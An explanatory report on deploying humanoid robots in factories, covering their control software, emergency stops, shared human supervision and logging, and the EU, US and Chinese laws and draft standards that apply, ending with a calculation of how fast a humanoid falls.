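# Humanoid Robots in Factories: Auditing Them, Stopping Them and Sharing Their Supervision

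## What humanoid robots do in factories and what is required of them

A humanoid robot has arms and a roughly human shape, moves on legs or a wheeled base, and is meant to work in spaces designed for people. It appeals to factories because they can keep their aisles, shelves and workstations as they are. The logistics company GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm have tested or deployed Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). Most such projects are small, and the robots mostly pick things up in one place and set them down in another.

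These robots are heavy, people work nearby, and much of the software that moves them was trained rather than programmed line by line. A person must therefore be able to stop or redirect the robot, several people must be able to share the job of watching it, and someone who was not there must be able to work out afterwards what happened.

### The machine

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, collected data on more than 160 models from over 120 companies and found an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg. Robots for industrial lifting can weigh much more. Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, stands 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and lifts 22.7 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (2026). A typical machine has cameras in the head, sometimes more in the palms, and sensors that measure the positions of its joints.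 Electric motors drive the joints, and Digit 5 has 30 of them. The hands may have five fingers or be simple grippers that staff swap to suit the job.

Nobody has settled what counts as a humanoid. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) define one as having a head or neck with sensors, two arms, legs and dexterous hands, and treat wheeled versions as variants that researchers should label as such. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that arms, legs and wheels come in too many combinations for one shape to serve as the definition. Her colleagues at ISO, the international standards body, classify the machines by what happens when the power goes off. A *dynamically stable* robot needs active control to stay upright and may fall without power, while a statically stable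 one stays standing. Two-legged walkers are dynamically stable, but a humanoid on a broad wheeled base may be statically stable, which makes it much easier to stop.

### From camera image to joint command

Two Figure 02 robots from Figure AI loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina (Assembly Magazine, 2025). Normally, an employee takes the parts from a rack or bin and places them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position while six-axis industrial arms weld them. BMW Group says the job requires speed and accuracy and can be physically demanding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the robot's targets as 84 seconds for the whole cycle, including 37 seconds to load three parts. The hard part was placing them within a tolerance of 5 millimetres in two seconds.

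Several layers of software turn a robot's view of a rack into the movement of its arm. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* gives a detailed public description of these layers. It covers a later system than the one at Spartanburg, but the layers apply to the same job.

The *task planner*, at the top, is a model that takes in the camera picture and an instruction in words, such as "put the next panel on the fixture", and passes down a compact numerical summary of the goal. It is slow, running at roughly 7 to 9 updates a second in the first version of Helix, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*.

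Next is the *learned controller*, a neural network that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. In Helix 02 it receives the planner's summary, images from the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the position of every joint, and it sets a target for each joint in the body 200 times a second. Engineers call a learned controller a *vision-language-action model* when it builds on a model trained on images and text and so accepts instructions in words. According to Figure's *Helix*, the controller is separate from the planner because large image-and-text models are general but slow, while the networks that drive robots are fast but not general.

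The *balance controller* converts joint targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second to keep the robot on its feet. Figure's version is also a neural network, with ten million parameters. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Agility also used simulation to develop whole-body control for Digit, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

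When the robot moves a panel, its head camera shows the rack and the planner's summary identifies the next panel. The learned controller moves a hand toward the panel's edge, corrects the path once the palm camera has the edge in view, and closes the fingers until the touch sensors register contact. As the robot takes the panel's weight, its centre of mass shifts forward, and the balance controller adjusts its posture to compensate. The robot then turns, steps, lowers the panel onto the fixture and lets go. In the two seconds it takes to place the panel, at Figure's rates, the learned controller issues about 400 sets of joint targets and the balance controller about 2,000 sets of motor commands. No supervisor can approve each of these, so human control has to consist of setting the task, limiting it, watching it and interrupting it.

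Figure reported these numbers itself, alongside a kitchen demonstration. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts for that demonstration. The numbers are good evidence of how the system fits together but poor evidence of how often it works.

A traditional fixed arm would do the same transfer by replaying a program. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes first-generation robots as repeating set motions with no sensory feedback, and second-generation robots as reacting to sensors through if-then rules. An engineer can read such an arm's program to find out why it moved as it did. A fence usually keeps people out, and if someone opens the gate, cutting the power brings the arm to rest. A humanoid can, at its best, cope with a panel that has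 slipped a little on the rack, but its path depends on what its cameras picked up at that moment, and an engineer can't read that path from a program.

A safety fence does not reliably distinguish conventional robots from humanoids. Collaborative robots limit their force so that they can work near people, and Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a safety certificate for a fast fixed arm that needs no fence. Most humanoids still work behind one. Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that every humanoid it has deployed in the field works behind physical barriers, although it designed Digit 5 to work without them.

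Agility's history also explains why there is a fourth layer, the *safety controller*. This is a separate computer that brings the robot to a safe condition when something goes wrong, whatever the learned software is doing. By its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. So the company put the safety controller on board, as a programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated computer that runs factory machinery. It also added a stop that slows the robot down before cutting its power, and a control pendant that lets the customer's staff intervene.

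### Hazards, safety functions and stops

The safety controller comes from functional safety, an older discipline with its own vocabulary. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the sharp edge of the panel, the gap between a metal hand and the fixture, or the robot's weight if it falls. In a *risk assessment*, engineers list the hazards of a machine in the place where it will work, estimate how likely each one is to cause an injury and how severe the injury could be, and decide what to do about it. Much of this falls to the *integrator*, the party that builds the robot into a particular workplace and task. The same robot poses different risks at a fixture with a door than in an open aisle.

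When engineers rely on the control system to reduce a risk, they specify a *safety function*, a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study by Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), specifies one for a small humanoid that moves cubes along a conveyor. If anyone presses the emergency stop or breaks the light curtain, a set of beams across the open side of the cell, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill and not move again until a person resets it by hand. A robot can generally stop for people without having a safety function that makes it do so. This one also had an obstacle detector that made it stop, but Ding and colleagues deliberately left the detector out of their safety case because they had not established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the system.

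The *performance level* is ISO 13849's grade, from a to e, for the reliability of a safety function. It depends on how much redundancy the design has, how long the parts last before they fail dangerously, what share of those failures the system detects, and how well the redundant channels resist a fault that affects both at once. These factors determine the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which is less than one in a million for level d and less than one in ten million for level e. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, from the button through the controller to the contactors that switch off the motor current. Its total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours. Engineers calculate this figure from component data because nobody could observe it. The humanoid's own reaction to a stop signal has no such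 figure yet, and therefore no performance level.

The risk assessment determines the level a function needs, which rises with the severity of the injury, how often people come within reach, and how hard it is for them to get out of the way. Agility's onboard safety PLC supports functions at level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. A high level does not prove that the function is the right one, because a stop that works every time can still make the robot fall on somebody.

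A person triggers an *emergency stop* by hand to avert danger. A safety device such as the light curtain triggers a *protective stop* automatically. Standards treat the emergency stop as a supplement, and in the Siemens cell the main protection came from the light curtain and the layout. The standard EN 60204-1 sorts stops into three stop categories, and an emergency stop has to belong to category 0 or 1:

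- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

When a legged robot is carrying a panel from rack to fixture, a category 0 stop will probably make it fall. A category 1 stop is safe only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power. A category 2 stop leaves it standing only as long as the balance controller keeps working.

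All three are supposed to reach a *safe state*, a condition of the robot, its load and its surroundings that can last without putting anyone at risk. The load matters because, as Ding and colleagues observe, an interruption during handling may leave the workpiece in an indeterminate position. A panel balanced on the lip of a fixture is still dangerous after the robot has stopped moving.

### Stopping, sharing and reconstructing

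A person may want to change what a robot is doing without stopping it. A worker who notices the robot reaching for a bent panel would rather have it take the next one than halt the welding line. An *intervention* is therefore any human act that changes what the robot is doing, whether a stop, a pause, a correction, a withdrawal of permission or a *takeover*, in which a person directly commands the robot's movements for a time. Figure used a narrower measure at Spartanburg. It counted the times a human had to pause or reset the robot, with a goal of zero per shift. This measure excludes cases where a worker straightens a panel on the rack so that the robot can grip it.

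The second requirement has no standard name. The term "co-supervision" is sometimes used, but it has no settled technical meaning. Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, quoted a US Defense Department report's claim that human operators supervise every autonomous system "at some level", and remarked that the meaning of supervision there still needed analysis. Here *co-supervision* means an arrangement in which several people, helped by automatic monitors, share the duty to watch and the right to intervene under written rules. At the fixture, these people might be an associate beside the cell with a pendant, a technician in another room who follows several robots on screens, and a shift lead who alone may authorise a restart. The light curtain also monitors the cell, but it cannot be held responsible. Adding people does not automatically improve supervision, and Moniz warned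 that human capacity to intervene can shrink as the interfaces grow in number and complexity.

*Auditability* means that an outsider can establish from preserved records what the robot did, on what inputs, with which software and under whose authority. The inputs matter because, as Yang and colleagues stress, a mistake in an early stage alters what every later stage receives. Their example is a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after its perception software misread the situation and its planner pulled over instead of staying still. In a factory, a camera might misjudge the panel's position by a centimetre, so that the hand grips off-centre, the balance controller compensates for an unexpected load, and the panel lands outside the 5 millimetre tolerance. A record of the motor commands alone would show the misplacement but not the camera error that caused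 it. Yang and colleagues also list hardware auditability separately from software auditability, which is useful because a fault such as a loose camera mount leaves no trace in the code.

Each of the three requirements is of little use without the others. A stop button doesn't help if nobody can both see the robot and reach the button, or if the only person within reach believes that the technician upstairs is responsible for stopping it. Engineers cannot learn from an intervention that nobody recorded. Suppose an associate halts the robot three times in a week because its left hand grips too close to the edge. If the log holds only "stopped" and "resumed", the engineers cannot tell her stops from those triggered by the light curtain, and the next software version will probably keep the fault. Figure's goal of zero interventions per shift has the same weakness, because a shift can also record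 zero interventions when nobody was in a position to catch the robot's mistakes.

The manual reset in the Siemens cell is a small example of all this. Somebody has to check that the cell is empty before acknowledging the stop. When two people are on duty, a written rule has to name which of them does it. If the robot then moves while a third person is still inside, finding out why will require a record of who acknowledged the stop and when.

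## Finding out which rules apply

Suppose a carmaker wants to load panels with the same model of humanoid, fixture and light curtain at plants in Bavaria, Alabama and Guangdong. The legal duties differ by location. In Bavaria, most fall on whoever supplies or assembles the machine. In Alabama, they fall almost entirely on the employer. In Guangdong, the employer has general safety duties, and the responsible ministry has only begun to plan mandatory standards for humanoids.

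At each plant, whoever specifies the project needs to know which laws and standards apply, from what date and to whom, and whether an outside body has to assess the robot. A law binds everyone it addresses, but a standard is a technical document agreed on by a committee of experts, and following it is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. In practice many companies have little choice because customers and regulators ask for certificates, as Carole Franklin of A3 pointed out, according to ZDNet Korea. A draft standard has no force, but it shows what the experts currently think is reasonable.

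### The European plant: who counts as the manufacturer

The relevant law in Bavaria is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The rules for each robot depend on the day the supplier first places that individual robot on the EU market. A robot lawfully placed on the market under the old directive can stay there, but another of the same model first placed on the market in February 2027 has to meet the new rules. A plant that starts with one humanoid and later orders nine more may therefore end up with robots under both sets of rules.

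Pilots get no general exemption. The regulation excludes machinery built specially for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories, but a body shop that makes cars for sale is unlikely to count as one. Exhibitors may show a non-compliant machine at a trade fair if a sign states that it does not comply. A trial in which the robot loads real panels probably counts as "putting into service", meaning the robot's first use for its intended purpose.

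Most duties fall on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, design the machine to meet the *essential health and safety requirements* in the regulation's Annex III, compile a technical file, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE marking. The manufacturer in this legal sense is often a company other than the robot's maker. A firm that builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use is also a manufacturer. If a carmaker's engineers combine the humanoid, the gripper, the fixture and the light curtain into a working cell, the carmaker takes on the manufacturer's duties for that cell. If it hires an integrator to supply the finished cell, the integrator normally takes them on.

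The robot maker's share of the responsibility depends on what it sells. *Partly completed machinery* is an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and that its maker intends only for building into something else. The maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, and whoever completes the machine is responsible for the whole. Makers of industrial arms have long sold them this way. Humanoids fit the category less well, because the European Union treats an assembly as complete machinery if it lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer intended. A robot that arrives with hands, legs and batteries and needs only a panel-loading program therefore looks like complete machinery. Before signing, the buyer should find out whether the robot comes with a declaration of incorporation or one for complete machinery, since that determines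 who has to show that it is safe.

When the robot comes from the United States or China, the importer must check that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment and drawn up the file. An importer who sells the robot under its own brand, or alters it in a way that might affect compliance, legally becomes the manufacturer. So does anyone who later makes a substantial modification, which can include a software change.

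The regulation governs the product, while the employer's duties in using it come from national law, which in the EU is based on separate directives about workplace safety and work equipment. The Bavarian plant must still assess the risks of its own workplace, train its staff and keep the equipment safe, even if the supplier's documents are all in order.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

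For most machines, the manufacturer does the conformity assessment alone. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. For the categories in Part A, the manufacturer must always involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products. For the categories in Part B, the manufacturer can assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

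Annex I has no entry for humanoids or for industrial robots in general, but it has two for machine learning, both in Part A. One covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and that show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, and there the notified body assesses only those systems.

The controller that moves the robot's hand towards a panel uses machine learning, but it does not ensure a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves to fulfil a protective measure, and in this cell the protective measure is the light curtain and the stop it triggers. If the controller misjudges the panel's edge, the panel ends up in the wrong place, but if it swings the arm to where a person might be, the light curtain should already have stopped the robot. This classification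 does not depend on the size of the network or how unpredictable the robot's movements are.

If cameras and a neural network that recognises people replace the light curtain and trigger the stop, the network carries out the protective measure. The manufacturer then needs a notified body if the network's behaviour counts as self-evolving. An ordinary light curtain belongs in Part B as a device designed to detect people. A safety controller like the one Agility put on board Digit also belongs there, as a logic unit that ensures safety functions. Plants usually buy such components already assessed.

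The balance controller is a harder case. In the Siemens cell, the safety function required the robot to reach a stable, balanced standstill. If a neural network keeps the robot upright while it stops, as Figure's balance controller would, the network takes part in the stop, and a notified body could reasonably conclude that it ensures a safety function. The manufacturer could answer that the fence protects people because it stands farther away than the robot can fall, so the network has no protective job. That answer is reasonable but requires a lot of floor space, since a robot the height of Digit 5 needs well over 1.8 metres of clear floor on every side. Where someone can stand within falling distance, the case for involving the notified body seems clearly stronger.

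A second uncertainty is the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which is missing from the regulation's list of definitions. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, so a network whose parameters the manufacturer has frozen would not be covered. Some wording in Annex III supports this reading, such as the requirement that manufacturers consider hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" after it goes on the market. On a broad reading, the term covers any behaviour that came out of training. This fits the regulation's apparent purpose better, because a person detector with frozen parameters is as hard to verify by reading its code as one that keeps learning. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk, and so does its customer.

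A maker of balancing humanoids may assess its product alone whether or not any harmonised standard exists, because the product is on neither list, while a maker of circular saws that lacks a suitable standard has to go to a notified body. The Commission could change this by adding balancing humanoids to Annex I. It can add a category to Part A if the category has a serious inherent risk and, among other possible grounds, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods of risk assessment for a new technology are uncertain. Both grounds plausibly hold for balancing humanoids. The Commission would still have to judge the risk serious. For that it is supposed to look at accident and near-miss data, and there can't be much of that while most humanoids work behind fences. Until it acts, a plant that wants an independent opinion has to require one in the purchase contract.

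### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. For AI in products, how these duties apply depends on the product laws listed in the act's Annex I. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the duties directly. For products covered by Section B, lawmakers add the duties through the product laws themselves.

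The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744 and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the Council can block within two months. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, as well as its rules on managing quality, keeping logs, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

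The change will affect few humanoids at first. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, reproduces the UK government's explanation of it. AI in machinery is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment, even if the maker can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. Products outside the Machinery Regulation's Annex I are therefore never high-risk by this route, and the UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

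The two laws use different notions of safety. Under the Omnibus, an AI system is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or mitigate risks, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. The controller that moves the arms of a 129 kg robot could well meet the second test, but it still isn't high-risk, because no entry in the Machinery Regulation's Annex I requires an outside assessment for it. The AI Act still applies to it in part, because the Omnibus exempts only high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the act. So a plant that uses an ordinary learned controller apparently still has the general duty to support its staff's AI literacy.

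For the systems that do qualify, the lawmakers added an interim presumption of conformity. Manufacturers would normally rely on harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation, but none of these covers high-risk AI yet. Until such standards exist, AI that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The maker of a learned person detector could therefore use the AI Act standards now and switch to the Machinery Regulation standards later.

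The presumption may be of little use in the short run. The Commission has yet to add most of the requirements the presumption is supposed to cover, and the European Union gave the late arrival of AI Act standards as one reason for passing the Omnibus. Even without those additions and standards, the existing essential health and safety requirements remain fully applicable, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses. From January 2027, these already include some for control systems with self-evolving behaviour.

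The main argument for the change was that some products were regulated twice. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Under the old arrangement, its manufacturer had to comply with the AI Act for the component and the Machinery Regulation for the complete machine. The Department for the Economy reports that Northern Irish businesses raised the same complexity with the UK government, and that industry received the Omnibus well.

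"Double assessment" overstates the burden. For Section A products, the AI Act already required manufacturers to follow the product law's assessment procedure and include the AI requirements in it. A robot maker would have faced one procedure, but with two sets of rules, two families of standards and notified bodies that needed extra competence. That is still a good reason to simplify, particularly for small integrators.

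Critics can point to a gap until 2028, in which a neural network may decide whether a robot stops for a person while no AI-specific rules on training data or human oversight apply to it. The move to Section B only partly explains this gap, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for products that stayed in Section A, such as toys and lifts, to the same date of 2 August 2028. Toy makers can already read what their duties will be, but robot makers have to wait for the Commission's acts. The UK government expects that the Commission may use these acts for further streamlining, and EUROGIP concludes that the effect will depend on their precise content. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not change the Machinery Regulation, so negotiators added this part of the law later, without a separate impact assessment.

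Employers' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act may also be lost for good. Among other things, the article requires employers who use high-risk AI at work to tell workers and their representatives before they start. Article 26 is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design and build machines, so an employer's duty has no obvious place there. German works councils have information rights under national law and would probably hear about a humanoid anyway, but workers in countries with weaker rules depend more on the duty that has disappeared. EUROGIP's account refers readers to the position that the European Trade Union Confederation, the umbrella body for national unions, took on the adoption of the Omnibus.

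Under the Omnibus, member states may now also let manufacturers test high-risk AI in machinery under real-world conditions, provided they first agree a test plan with the authority. The Bavarian plant could use this route to pilot a learned person detector before its maker had completed the assessment, but only if Germany adopts such a framework.

### A standard for the arms, a draft for the legs

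A manufacturer that assesses its own product usually relies on standards. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into applications and cells, including those where people and robots share a space. Much of the standard is directly useful for a humanoid that stands at a fixture and moves panels, including its guidance for integrators on guarding the cell, arranging the reset and dealing with contact between an arm and a person.

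None of three existing ISO standards fully covers a legged humanoid in a factory, according to a proposal for a new standard that BSI, the British standards body, put on its website. ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial environments.

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots", whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by early 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, according to ZDNet Korea. The plan allows 36 months, which would put publication in about May 2028. Franklin called that quick for a standard. In June 2026 ISO's project page showed stage 30.20, meaning that the committee's members had begun to comment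 on a committee draft. ISO's national members still have to vote on a later draft before publication.

European adoption is under way in parallel. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a planned European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, with a start date of 9 January 2026. This matters to the Bavarian plant because only a European version with a reference in the Official Journal can give a presumption of conformity. That reference may not be published at the same time as the standard.

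The scope of the draft has some consequences that a buyer might not expect:

- It covers workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. A humanoid that restocks shelves in an open shop is outside it.
- It leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are *solely* under an operator's control. A humanoid that a technician steers by remote control all day is therefore outside. One that walks by itself and hands over control now and then appears to be inside, even though the person may be steering at the moment of an accident.
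- It does not deal with the hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres or dangerous loads such as molten metal, so cold stores and foundries will need additional analysis.
- Part 1 addresses the robot. Part 2, on integrating such robots into applications, is still to come, and it is the integrator who decides where the fence goes and who may enter.

A humanoid on a broad wheeled base that stands safely without power does not fall under the rules for robots that must actively balance. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots, which excludes machines with actively controlled stability. Two versions of one product, with the same arms and the same learned controller, could therefore end up under different standards because their bases differ. That is defensible, since the wheeled version doesn't fall when someone cuts the power, but purchasing departments should know about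 the difference when they compare certificates.

The Bavarian plant can still use a legged humanoid without a published standard, but the robot's manufacturer has to argue directly from Annex III that it complies. Some of the annex's requirements are awkward for a machine that needs power to stand. Machinery must be stable enough to avoid falling, and a power interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation. Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The committee draft could help with that argument, but quoting it gives no presumption of conformity.

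### The American plant

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules at the Alabama plant, and the employer must comply with them. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Its broadest tool is the *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires every employer to keep its workplace free from recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. For a citation under this clause to be upheld, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

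An employer can hardly claim that it did not recognize the hazard of a fall if the robot's manual warns that the machine may collapse when someone presses the emergency stop. Industry standards can also show that an industry knows about a hazard and how to control it, which gives ANSI/A3 R15.06, the voluntary US national standard for industrial robots, its legal weight. Its 2025 edition adopts ISO 10218:2025 and, like the ISO standard, does not address walking. OSHA can therefore point to a detailed American standard for hazards from the arm, but for a fall it would have to rely on manuals, incident reports, the employer's own risk assessment and perhaps the existence of the ISO project.

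The clause protects an employer's own employees. When the plant's workers and the robot vendor's technicians work around the same cell, both employers have duties, and a contract between them does not remove either one's responsibility to OSHA.

The more specific rule is OSHA's standard on controlling hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147, known as *lockout/tagout*. Before workers service or maintain a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy, they must shut it down, isolate it from its energy sources, put a lock on the isolating device, make stored energy safe and check that the isolation worked. When several people work on the machine, each must attach a personal lock or tag, so that nobody restores power while a colleague is still working on it.

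Lockout is hard to apply to a balancing humanoid. OSHA does not accept push buttons and other control-circuit devices as energy isolation, so pressing the emergency stop is not a lockout. An upright robot also stores energy because it can fall, so someone has to lower it, hang it from a support or dock it before cutting the power. The plant needs a written procedure that starts with the robot's posture.

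Lockout does not normally apply during production, but it does when a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone. Minor, routine tasks that are integral to production are exempt if other measures protect the worker effectively. People will argue about whether lockout applies when a worker straightens a panel on the rack while the robot stands two metres away with its motors on. The safest course is to decide this in writing before the first shift.

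No outside body has to assess the robot's safety functions before the Alabama plant switches it on. OSHA's rules require approval for much of the electrical equipment in workplaces, often by a recognised testing laboratory, but that approval concerns hazards such as shock and fire. It provides little evidence of whether the robot can stop without falling. Some states, including South Carolina, where BMW tested Figure's robots, run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

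### The Chinese plant

China is writing rules quickly, but as of December 2026 its rules for humanoids are still plans. The employer in Guangdong remains responsible under general work-safety law. Besides that law, the two documents to know come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

The first is a draft guideline for a national system of humanoid standards, which MIIT opened for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover testing, key technologies, applications and safety governance, and would include a method for grading what a humanoid can do and a system of unique identifiers. For industry, the standards would set requirements for operating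 ability and for coping with the environment in structured and semi-structured workplaces. The guideline is a plan for writing standards, so a plant cannot yet comply with it.

The second is a set of proposals from 2 December 2026. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that MIIT sought comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards. Chinese standards may be mandatory or recommended, and a mandatory one binds much as a law does. The most prominent of the nine concerns ethical design. The ministry mainly has in mind robots used in homes, care and childcare, and many of the provisions, such as a single control that turns off a robot's emotional mode, are irrelevant to panels. Some would still apply in factories. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, and the standard would cover how to trace responsibility. It would also allocate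 duties among developers, manufacturers and operators, as Global Times explains in *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

For a factory, two of the other eight proposals matter more, one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The December consultation was only about whether to start these projects, so their content, their dates and any role for outside testing are still open. Meanwhile, China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times, and in June MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies began a programme that aims for regular deployment in representative settings by the end of the year. A company ordering now would benefit from a contract that requires the supplier to upgrade the robots once the mandatory standards appear.

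Chinese rules can also affect the other two plants. From 29 December 2026, exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots out of China, along with specified joints, software and technologies. If the carmaker buys a Chinese humanoid for Bavaria or Alabama, it should ask whether replacement joints and software updates will need licences too, because a delay in exporting a safety fix would leave the fault in the robot.

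### Five functions and the texts behind them

The table below lists the existing provisions for the functions that most concern the people around the robot. The binding clauses come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, because only the EU has binding text this detailed. In the United States, the general duty clause covers all five rows, and the lockout rules also cover servicing. China has no binding text written for humanoids in any row. "Delegated acts" means the AI requirements due by August 2028, which will apply only to high-risk systems.

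| Function | Binding text (EU) | Draft or planned text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Annex III, 1.2.4 on stopping and 1.2.6 on loss of power or connection | ISO 25785-1; China's planned mechanical and electrical safety standards | No published standard for bringing a balancing robot to a safe state |
| Takeover | Annex III, 1.2.2 on several control positions and 1.2.5 on control modes | ISO 25785-1, except for robots that an operator alone steers | No specific rules for handing control from a learned controller to a person and back |
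| Supervision | Annex III, 3.2.4 on the remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery | Delegated acts reflecting the AI Act's human oversight | Nothing on how several people divide the watching, or how many robots one person may watch |
| Logging | Annex III, 1.2.1 on records of interventions, safety software versions and safety-related decisions | Delegated acts on logs; China's planned identifier and tracing of responsibility | No clear duty to record what a learned controller without a safety function perceived and did |
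| Software change | Article 18 on substantial modification; Annex III, 1.1.9 on identifying installed software | Delegated acts on quality management and monitoring after sale; ISO's planned part on integration | No agreed test for when retraining a controller amounts to a substantial modification |

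## Specifying a stop for a robot that has to balance

After a power cut, a fixed industrial arm can stay in place because brakes clamp its joints and floor bolts carry the load. Safety engineers call such a machine *fail-passive*, meaning that its safe state needs neither energy nor software. A robot standing on two legs has no such state, since it needs its motors to balance. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*, because the usual methods for certifying a stop assume that a machine is safe once its power is off.

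Prather and Keller point out that engineers have to assume that a humanoid locked in one pose is unstable, even with every joint braked. It is standing on two small feet, so a slight lean or nudge can tip it over. The business newspaper Mint quotes Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, who warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". In the same article, makers said they knew of nobody who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. Most of these robots still work behind barriers, so that record is weak evidence about what would happen without the barriers.

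### How hard a humanoid falls

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. It treats the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey, 1.63 m tall and 66 kg, as a uniform, rigid rod that pivots about its feet without slipping. The rod's centre of mass is at half its height, 0.815 m above the floor. If the rod starts at rest with a tilt of 0.05 radians, just under 3 degrees, its centre of mass is 4 cm ahead of the pivot.

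Gravity releases mgL/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules as the rod falls flat on the floor. A 10 kg toolbox would have to drop 5.4 metres to gain as much. All of this energy goes into rotation. The rod's moment of inertia is mL²/3, so it reaches an angular speed of √(3g/L) and the head hits the floor at √(3gL) ≈ 6.9 m/s. A ball dropped from the same height would land at 5.7 m/s. The head lands faster because the rod is rigid and the lower parts of the body transfer some of their energy to the top.

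The fall starts slowly. At small angles the turning effect of gravity is proportional to the tilt, so the tilt grows as 0.05 × cosh(λt), with λ = √(3g/2L) ≈ 3.0 per second. By this formula the robot reaches the floor in about 1.4 seconds, and integrating the full equation, which also holds at large angles, gives the same time. After one second the robot has tilted by a little under 30 degrees, and it falls the remaining 60 in about 0.4 seconds. Its head would hit the chest of someone standing a metre in front of it after 1.1 seconds, at roughly 3 m/s. A bystander therefore gets about a second of warning, and for most of that time the robot seems only to be leaning.

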